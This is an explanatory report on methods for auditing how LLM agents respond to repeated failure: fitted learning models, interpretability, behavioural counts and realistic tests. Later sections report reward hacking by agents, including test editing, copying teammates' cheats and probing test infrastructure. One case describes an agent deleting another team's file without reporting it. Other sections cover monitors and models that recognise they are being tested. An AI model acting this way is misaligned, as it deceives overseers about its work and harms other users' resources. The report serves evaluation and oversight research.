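The researchers searched the activations using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a list of activations into a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the original list from them. This helps because a single activation may mix several concepts. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks of layers in each task, then correlated every feature with the δ of a Q-learning model.

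| Task | What Llama does | Correlation with δ | Effect of switching the features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Chooses a route to earn points | 0.58 | Earns less |
| Grid | Predicts the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid | 0.75 or more | Predicts less accurately |
| Graph | Predicts the next word in a random walk between 15 linked words | 0.60 | Accuracy falls from 24.3% to 18.9% |

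In the two-step task, the feature that correlated most strongly with δ was in block 34, and it jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the routes halfway through a run. Its correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and δ share about a third of their variation. That probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because the researchers picked the highest correlation from all 80 blocks.

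The interventions are stronger evidence. Setting this one feature to zero before each choice significantly reduced Llama's earnings and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. When the researchers switched off the feature in the same block that correlated least with δ, the choices did not become less like Q-learning. Clamping the TD feature at −10 weakened the match between later features and both V and δ. A stricter control would have been a feature that was just as active but tracked something else, since a feature that correlates with nothing may also have little effect.

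In the grid task, Llama predicted the same moves less accurately when the prompt gave random rewards, which shows that it used the rewards. The graph task had no rewards, and δ was the error in predicting which words would come up later. The best possible accuracy was about 25%, so switching off one feature removed a noticeable part of what Llama had learned. But the match with δ recovered quickly in later blocks, which suggests that the network can compute such a signal in more than one place.

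These experiments are good evidence that Llama 3 70B uses something like a prediction error. They don't measure its α−, because the Q-learning model had a single learning rate for good and bad surprises. An auditor would still have to compare how far an internal value signal falls after a loss with how far it rises after a win.

In a bandit task, the auditor would also have to rule out a much simpler signal. Suppose an agent keeps choosing an option with fixed odds, and its estimate V follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The correlation between the prediction error and the outcome itself is then

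√(1 − α/2)

which is 0.95 for α = 0.2. A feature that only recorded whether the last trial was a win would look like a nearly perfect prediction-error signal. To tell them apart, the auditor can compare wins that follow a good streak with wins that follow a bad one. A prediction error should be smaller after the good streak, while a record of the outcome should be the same. The two-step task partly avoids this problem because the first choice always earns zero, so any error there comes from a change in expected value.

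### Steering an agent towards exploration

*Steering* means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it generates text. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) used it to change how much an agent explores. The agent, which ran on Mixtral-8x7B, wrote a short thought and then pressed one of two buttons. Each button's payoffs had a standard deviation of 10. The agent soon settled on one button, even when both averaged 100. When the averages were 99 and 101, it often settled on the lower-paying one.

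Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed this, even at temperatures so high that the agent stopped giving valid answers. Temperature adds randomness to individual tokens, but the agent may already have settled on an action. In one late round that the researchers examined, nothing the agent wrote in its thought affected which button it chose. This might also explain why temperature had no significant effect on the fitted parameters in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*.

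To build the steering vector, Rahn and colleagues sampled 25 answers at each point in each run and calculated the entropy h of the choices. It is 0 when all the answers pick the same button and about 0.69 when they split evenly. The vector is

u = (1/Z) Σ h(z − z̄)

where z is the list of activations just before the agent answers, z̄ is its average over that run, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Points where the agent was undecided therefore count most, and subtracting z̄ removes whatever is particular to one run. In new runs, the researchers added 2u to the activations at layer 16.

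The steered agent was much less likely to commit early, and its entropy rose far more than temperature could raise it. Its thoughts also changed. Given one history, the ordinary agent expressed confidence in Button 2, while the steered agent said that both buttons varied a lot and went back to Button 1. Shuffling the numbers in the vector removed the effect on entropy, so the vector's direction mattered, not just its size. A vector built from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

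The researchers conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions, but the vector may partly represent time within the run. Entropy dropped rapidly as runs went on, so the undecided points were mostly early, and steering may make the agent behave as though the run had just begun. Building the vector only from points at the same trial number would test this.

Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee good exploration, since an agent that chose by coin toss would have the highest entropy possible. The horizon task would show whether a steered agent seeks out the option it knows less about or just chooses more randomly.

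### Information the network holds but does not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the agent may not act on it. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a linear probe could recover the relative values of an agent's possible actions even when the agent preferred a worse one. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the choice. A transformation learned from how activations naturally vary with action values worked more consistently, particularly in later layers.

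An agent may keep retrying the failing command even though its activations contain the information that another approach is better. A model fitted to its choices could then give a low α−, as though the agent had learned little from the failures. Wang and colleagues suggest responding to a low α− by making the agent explain what each failure implies, but that might not help much here, because the problem would lie in how the agent turns its estimate into an action.

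*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports an even clearer separation. Language models predicted sequences produced by a hidden state that changes from time to time, much as the better option does in a reversal task. A probe accurately recovered the correct belief about the hidden state from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. But interventions on that belief failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the full set of activations at that point. An auditor who stopped at the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on this belief.

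Other researchers have studied how information about rewards in the input reaches later computation. They looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B's input contained its earlier attempts at creative writing, each with a reward of 1 or 10. Many heads attended more to the high-reward attempts, and others to the low-reward ones. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) intervened on heads that track scores, which changed how strongly the scores influenced what the model learned from its input.

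These heads are natural candidates for internal counterparts of α+ and α−. An auditor could weaken the heads that attend to low rewards and check whether the agent then stays longer with a losing option while responding to wins as before.

### Signals outside bandit tasks

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched for value signals inside models as they solved mathematics problems. They defined the value of a partial answer as the probability that continuing it would lead to a correct result. A probe using fewer than 1% of a layer's activations could predict success about as well as one using all of them, and they call the selected neurons *value neurons*. They also found *dopamine neurons*, which track jumps in value from one paragraph to the next. To measure those jumps, they had the model finish each partial answer several times and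 estimated its chance of success.

The researchers set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a 7B model, one layer at a time. Across the four layers they tested, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons had little effect on answers to factual questions in the one layer where the researchers checked this.

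Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may just have large activations. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%, which looks more like general damage to the network than the loss of its value estimate alone. These neurons also track whether the model is about to solve a problem, so they don't show how it would learn from a series of wins and losses.

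*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) studies a task closer to an agent's ordinary work. Qwen3-14B planned trips with tools and had to satisfy several hard constraints before submitting a plan. Late in the task, its activations showed an identifiable state biased towards submission, which the researchers call pressure. If similar states occur in repair work, an agent might stop because the session has been long, regardless of what its last few commands returned, and α+, α− and β would not capture that effect.

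### What the tools can do at present

Researchers at two large developers have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may reveal less.

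Translating activations into text is one of the more practical approaches. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describe a method for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions eventually account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the original activations.

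The team used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions would be useful in a bandit audit, where searching the written reasoning can find only explicit mentions of a test. An auditor could also read them just after a loss, although they would not provide a number to compare between agents.

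The descriptions can be wrong in their details. When the model processes a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but steering the model with the edited version worked only about half the time. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

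### Comparison with fitting

An auditor can fit a learning model using only choices and payoffs, but reading or changing activations requires running the network with access to its weights. This is why nearly all the experiments above used open models. An operator choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would have to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic to do the internal analysis, and neither company could do it on the other's model. The operator would learn little about these two models by studying an open one instead, since learning dispositions differ between models.

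Fitting a learning model also takes less **labour and compute** than examining internals. Demircan and colleagues trained 240 autoencoders for three tasks, and the weights of Llama 3 70B alone occupy about 140 GB at the usual precision. Rahn and colleagues needed 25 answers for each point in a run, whereas an auditor who fits a learning model needs one. Examining internals may require less of both in future. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons in open models without training a dictionary of features or labelling examples. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

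The main advantage of internal analysis is that it can test causes inside the network. An auditor who sees only an agent's choices can still run experiments, such as changing wins to losses in a saved history, but these show only that outcomes affect choices. They can't show whether an agent that repeats a choice after a loss failed to lower its estimate of that option's value or lowered it and chose the option anyway. An auditor could distinguish these cases by reading the network's value signal and then changing it, as long as the intervention doesn't damage the network in other ways.

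Neither approach has solved the problem of moving from a bandit task to real work. Demircan and colleagues caution that their autoencoders are task-specific. Rahn and colleagues' vector carried over from buttons to slot machines, but these are two descriptions of the same bandit. Steering itself is possible in real work, though. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) cites TACT, a method that steers coding agents away from overthinking and overacting.

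Knowing when to steer is harder. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), uncertainty measures identified which agent runs would fail, but no single measure reliably located the step at which steering would help. A method that learned from experiments when to steer did better than leaving the agent alone in all 12 settings, but the experiments required re-running the agent from every step with each of four kinds of steering.

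Internal signals have one advantage in deployment. A probe can produce a reading at any step, whereas a fitted model needs a fixed list of options and a score for every outcome. To test whether the reading means the same thing in deployment, researchers could train a value probe in a reversal task and apply it to repair tasks with injected faults. They could then check whether the reading falls after each failed call and whether a low reading predicts that the agent is about to change its approach.

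### Using fitted values to search the network

An auditor with access to the weights can combine the two methods. Fitting a learning model gives an estimated value and a prediction error for every trial, which the auditor can then look for in the activations. Intervening on the matching signals tests whether they affect the agent's choices. Demircan and colleagues took a similar approach, using a Q-learning model to generate the quantities they searched for.

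Any error in the learning model carries over into the search. Suppose an agent really lowers its estimates with α− = 0.3 but also has a strong habit of repeating itself, and the auditor fits a model without perseveration and gets α− = 0.03. With wins scored as +1, losses as −1 and a starting value of 0.8, the prediction errors over five losses in a row are:

| Loss | With the true α− of 0.3 | With the fitted α− of 0.03 |
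|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| 2 | −1.26 | −1.75 |
| 3 | −0.88 | −1.69 |
| 4 | −0.62 | −1.64 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −1.59 |

The real signal fades as the agent comes to expect losses, but the fitted model predicts a signal that barely changes. A search based on the fitted model would therefore favour a feature that only records losses. The auditor might then take this feature as confirmation that α− is low, although the same mistake produced both the low estimate and the choice of feature.

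Decisions made during the analysis can also inflate the match. In the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues averaged δ over the last four transitions because this gave a good fit to both Llama's behaviour and its activations. The correlation of 0.58 is therefore not fully independent of the activations it describes. An auditor should choose such settings using only the agent's choices, or test them on runs that were not used to select them.

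A better safeguard is to get some targets without using a learning model, as Xu and colleagues did by having the language model finish each partial answer several times. For a bandit task, the auditor can measure a candidate value signal on saved histories, then measure it again with the wins and losses swapped. If the signal changes strongly but the agent's next choice does not, the auditor should add perseveration to the learning model and refit it before searching for prediction errors.

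## Measuring the agent's behaviour directly instead

An auditor can also count what the agent does, without using a learning model or the network's weights. The operator with the failing command mainly wants to know how many failed calls the agent makes before it changes its approach. The auditor can count those calls directly, so a fitted parameter is worth the trouble only if it improves on that count.

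### Raw counts

The lose-shift rate requires only the agent's choices and their outcomes, so an auditor can calculate it from ordinary work logs as well as from a bandit task. Counting the trials before a switch also requires knowing when the payoffs changed. Regret requires the true odds of every option, which the auditor sets in a bandit task but rarely knows in real work.

Counting how often an agent switches its choice after a loss takes little data. In the task with planets E and V, GPT-5.2 lost about 120 of the 250 trials in each run. Twenty such runs contain roughly 2,400 losses, enough to estimate a lose-shift rate of 0.21 with a standard error of just under one percentage point, if the losses are treated as independent. For GPT-6 Astra, 20 runs would cost about $330, a tenth of the price of the 200-run design. Fitting a model uses the same choices, so it mostly adds analyst time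 for comparing models, testing recovery and running simulations.

Counting trials doesn't require a learning model, but the result depends on how the count is defined. Wang and colleagues measured both persistence, which is how long each agent stayed with the old planet, and delay, which is how long it took to pick the newly better one. With two planets, these numbers are identical whenever the better planet has changed. Yet for Gemini and GPT-5.2, persistence was 7 to 11 trials and delay was 3 to 7. The gap probably comes from switches back to the planet the agent already preferred, which lengthen persistence but give a delay of zero.

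### What a fit adds to a count

Two agents can have the same lose-shift rate but behave differently. Suppose a command always fails. Agent A has a 20% chance of switching after each failure, while agent B always switches after the fifth failure in a row. Both have a lose-shift rate of 20% on this command and make five failed calls on average. But agent A is still retrying after ten failures in 11% of cases, and agent B never is. If the command instead fails at random half the time, agent A's lose-shift rate stays at 20%, while agent B's falls to about 3% because five failures in a row are rare.

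A learning model can represent this difference because its estimate for the command falls with each failure. An auditor could fit the model at one failure rate and simulate behaviour at the other. The lose-shift rate alone would give the same forecast for both agents.

The auditor could get much of this information by calculating separately how often the agent switches after one failure, after two in a row, and so on. For agent A the rate is flat, and for agent B it jumps from 0 to 100% at five. This avoids the assumptions of the Rescorla-Wagner model, but there is little data on long streaks. For an option that works 80% of the time, only about one choice in 3,000 begins a streak of five failures. Streaks are much more common just after a reversal, if the agent keeps choosing the same option for long enough. The auditor also can't use these rates to predict what the agent will do after 40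 failures if the longest recorded streak is 12. A fitted model can make that prediction, provided its equations still hold for streaks that long.

Regret, too, can hide differences in how agents explore. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, ordinary chat models had about as much regret as people in the stable two-armed task, although the fits showed almost no directed exploration. When payoffs drifted, the same models accumulated regret much faster than people did. The exploration bonus fitted in the stable task was therefore a better predictor of this weakness than regret in that task. It was still imperfect, because reasoning models with a human-like bonus in the stable task also did worse than people in the drifting one.

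However, the causes a fit identifies may not be real. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same counts, but Wang and colleagues attribute Gemini's rigidity mainly to an exaggerated gap between the two planets' values, and GPT-5.2's to a mixture of causes. If they are right, making the agent explain each loss should help GPT-5.2 more than Gemini. They did not test this prediction, so the similarity in counts is better established than the difference in mechanisms.

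So an auditor should calculate the counts first. Fitting a model is worth adding when the operator has to choose a remedy, or needs to predict the agent's behaviour under a pattern of failures that nobody has tested.

### Benchmarks of exploration

Several benchmarks score exploration without fitting a learning model. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies* describes two from 2024. In EVOLvE, Nie and colleagues tested language models on BanditBench, a set of tasks with either binary or continuous payoffs, some of which provide extra information that helps predict the payoffs. They also fine-tuned models on records of runs by optimal algorithms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used bandits with binary payoffs and relied on surrogate statistics, which can reveal a failure to explore before it has much effect on the total reward. One is the share of runs in which the agent never picks the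 best option in the second half of the run.

These tests cost about as much per choice as any other bandit task. They show how far an agent falls short of a good algorithm, but an agent that stopped exploring out of habit and one that misjudged the payoffs could get the same score. The comparison is also less meaningful when payoffs change, because the standard algorithms' guarantees no longer apply. In the task with drifting payoffs, people had lower regret than the algorithms.

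ARC-AGI-3 is much less like a bandit. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules or stated goal. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it uses on each level with the number people used when they first saw the game. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people did, so repeating an action that achieves nothing lowers its score.

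The best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves.

Testing an agent on these games is expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of $26,098 for that model at maximum reasoning on the standard setup, which is about eight times the cost of the 200-run bandit design. At medium reasoning, the model cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%, because an agent that reasons less needs more actions.

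The benchmark is meant to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, but the score combines all four. A low score might mean the agent never tried the right action, or that it tried it but misread the result. For the operator with the failing command, the action logs would be more useful than the score. An auditor could count how often the agent repeats an action that left the grid unchanged, which comes close to measuring its lose-shift rate in a game whose rules it doesn't know.

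### Cheating when the honest route fails

An agent whose command keeps failing can cheat, which no bandit task allows. If the operator accepts any repair that passes the tests, the agent can edit the tests. This is *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's checks without doing what the task was for.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

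| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The largest differences are far too big to be due to chance, but the small ones could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so this test can't reliably distinguish it from Gemini 4 Neon. The operator can read these results for free because Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so the operator can't run them inside its own program.

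The rates also don't show what prompted the cheating. An agent might cheat because the honest route failed or because cheating was quicker from the start. An auditor could find out by putting the same shortcut into two versions of a repair task, one where the failing command soon starts working and one where it never does. If the agent cheats only in the second version, repeated failure is probably the cause.

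Planting the shortcut also makes cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks, so a program can check automatically whether the agent used one. The alternative is to have another language model review what the agent did. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses such a monitor and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. A planted shortcut avoids that problem only for the cheat the auditor thought of.

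### Responses to penalties and corrections

The tests that come closest to measuring sensitivity to punishment vary only the feedback and compare what agents do next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In some experiments, this record contained a teammate's cheat, and only its label differed. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

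The label clearly mattered, so the agents did respond to the outcome, but they also responded to the example itself, whatever its outcome. In a bandit, this second response would look like imitation or habit, and a two-rate model would probably fit it as a low α−. Another explanation is that a rejected cheat shows an agent that cheating is possible, which adds an option if the agent had not thought of it. A bandit task can't capture this discovery, and the Rescorla-Wagner model can't represent it because it starts with a fixed list of options.

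The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Few bandit studies test whether the effect of feedback persists in a different task.

An auditor could use the same design for the failing command. Both versions of the log would record that a previous agent had tried a particular workaround, and they would differ only in whether it had worked. The auditor would then compare how often the agent tries the workaround with each version, and with no such entry in the log, to separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of seeing the example.

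Threatened penalties are easier to test but provide less information about learning. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but cheating increased in four models. Those increases should be interpreted cautiously, because the total of 1,518 attempts implies one per model, task and prompt, so a single extra cheat raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points. Agents also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. The agents were responding to a warning, not to a penalty they had received, so an agent could do well on this test and still learn nothing from an actual failure.

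### Sensitivity to the setup

Results on realistic tests, like those on bandits, depend on the program around the model, which can matter more than the choice of model. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with one that kept its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in an ordinary test. Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% from it with a program that made it write each game's rules as code, test the code against what had happened, and use it to plan. For games on which it scored below 80, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which explains a little of the gain but certainly not most of it.

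Memory accounts for much of the difference. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. However, summarising old history made a small Qwen agent loop more often. The effect of condensing presumably depends on what the summary keeps, and operators can measure it only by testing the program they will use.

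**Saturation** affects scores that have a best possible value. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost 0% to 100% in eight months, and ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027. Cheating rates saturate near 0%. One cheat in five runs of a single scenario gives an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios, so the tracker will have trouble ranking models that cheat less than GPT-6.2 Astra. Total reward in a stable bandit also saturates. The lose-shift rate and α− don't, because neither 0 nor 1 is best in every situation, and even very capable agents can differ on them.

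**Test recognition** is a problem when an agent behaves differently because it knows it is being watched. Anthropic measured how realistic its automated coding audits were by giving a language-model judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit half the time. For reward-hacking scenarios, the judge picked the audit only 4.6% of the time on average. This rose to 32.8% when the program running the audits had access to real system prompts, tools and codebases. Anthropic found this measure more reliable than counting how often a model mentions being tested.

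A transcript may look artificial to the judge even if it didn't to the agent, which sees the situation one step at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Bandits are easier to recognise than realistic tests, but recognition probably distorts their results less, because an agent that recognises a cheating test can also tell which behaviour the auditor wants to see. The way to look good in a bandit is less obvious, although a model that recognises the experiment may play a textbook strategy.

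An operator can make a more realistic test than an outside auditor because it has logs of real sessions. It could cut a session off after a command that worked, replace that command's result with an error, and let the agent continue from there in an isolated copy of the system.

### Choosing a method for the failing command

| | Parameter fitting | Raw counts | Realistic tests | Internal analysis |
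|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | $33 to $3,300 in model calls for 200 runs, plus modelling work | The same data or less, with little analysis | Free for published results; up to $48,000 for ARC-AGI-3 | Hardware for a large network and specialist labour |
| **Access** | Choices and outcomes | Choices and outcomes; true odds for regret | The agent inside its program | The weights |
| **Interpretability** | Suggests causes, if the learning model is right | Clear about what happened, not why | Clear about what happened, with many possible causes | Can test causes inside the network |
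| **Robustness** | Depends on the fitted model, especially for α+ | Depends on the schedule and the definition | Can change greatly with the setup | Often specific to one task |
| **Closeness to deployment** | Low | Low in a bandit, high in work logs | High in the operator's own program | Low so far |

For the failing command, the operator should start with a realistic test, which can be cheaper than a bandit. Suppose an auditor runs 100 repair tasks, half with a temporary fault and half with a permanent one. If each task takes 40 steps, with an average of 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per step, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1,400 without caching. The 200-run bandit costs more, at $3,300, because it needs 50,000 calls instead of 4,000. Most of the effort goes into building the tasks and checking that the permanent faults are permanent.

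The auditor can then count wasted calls, premature stops and cheating directly from the logs. If these counts are acceptable, the operator doesn't need to know α−.

If the agent retries for too long, the right fix depends on the cause. An agent that learns too little from failures might improve if the program makes it explain each failure, while one that repeats itself out of habit might need a program that blocks an identical call after a few attempts. Swapping successes and failures in saved histories can distinguish these two cases, and fitting a model with a perseveration term can then estimate how strong each tendency is. Analysing the model's internals is worth the effort only if the weights are available and the agent's choices still leave the cause unclear.

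A bandit's cost advantage is clearer when the operator has many candidate models. Screening 20 models by their lose-shift rates, with 20 runs each, would cost at most about $6,600 if every model were as expensive as GPT-6 Astra, compared with $28,000 for the repair tasks. But this screening could eliminate a model that does well with the operator's system prompt, as GPT-5.5 did in Ye's tool-switching test.
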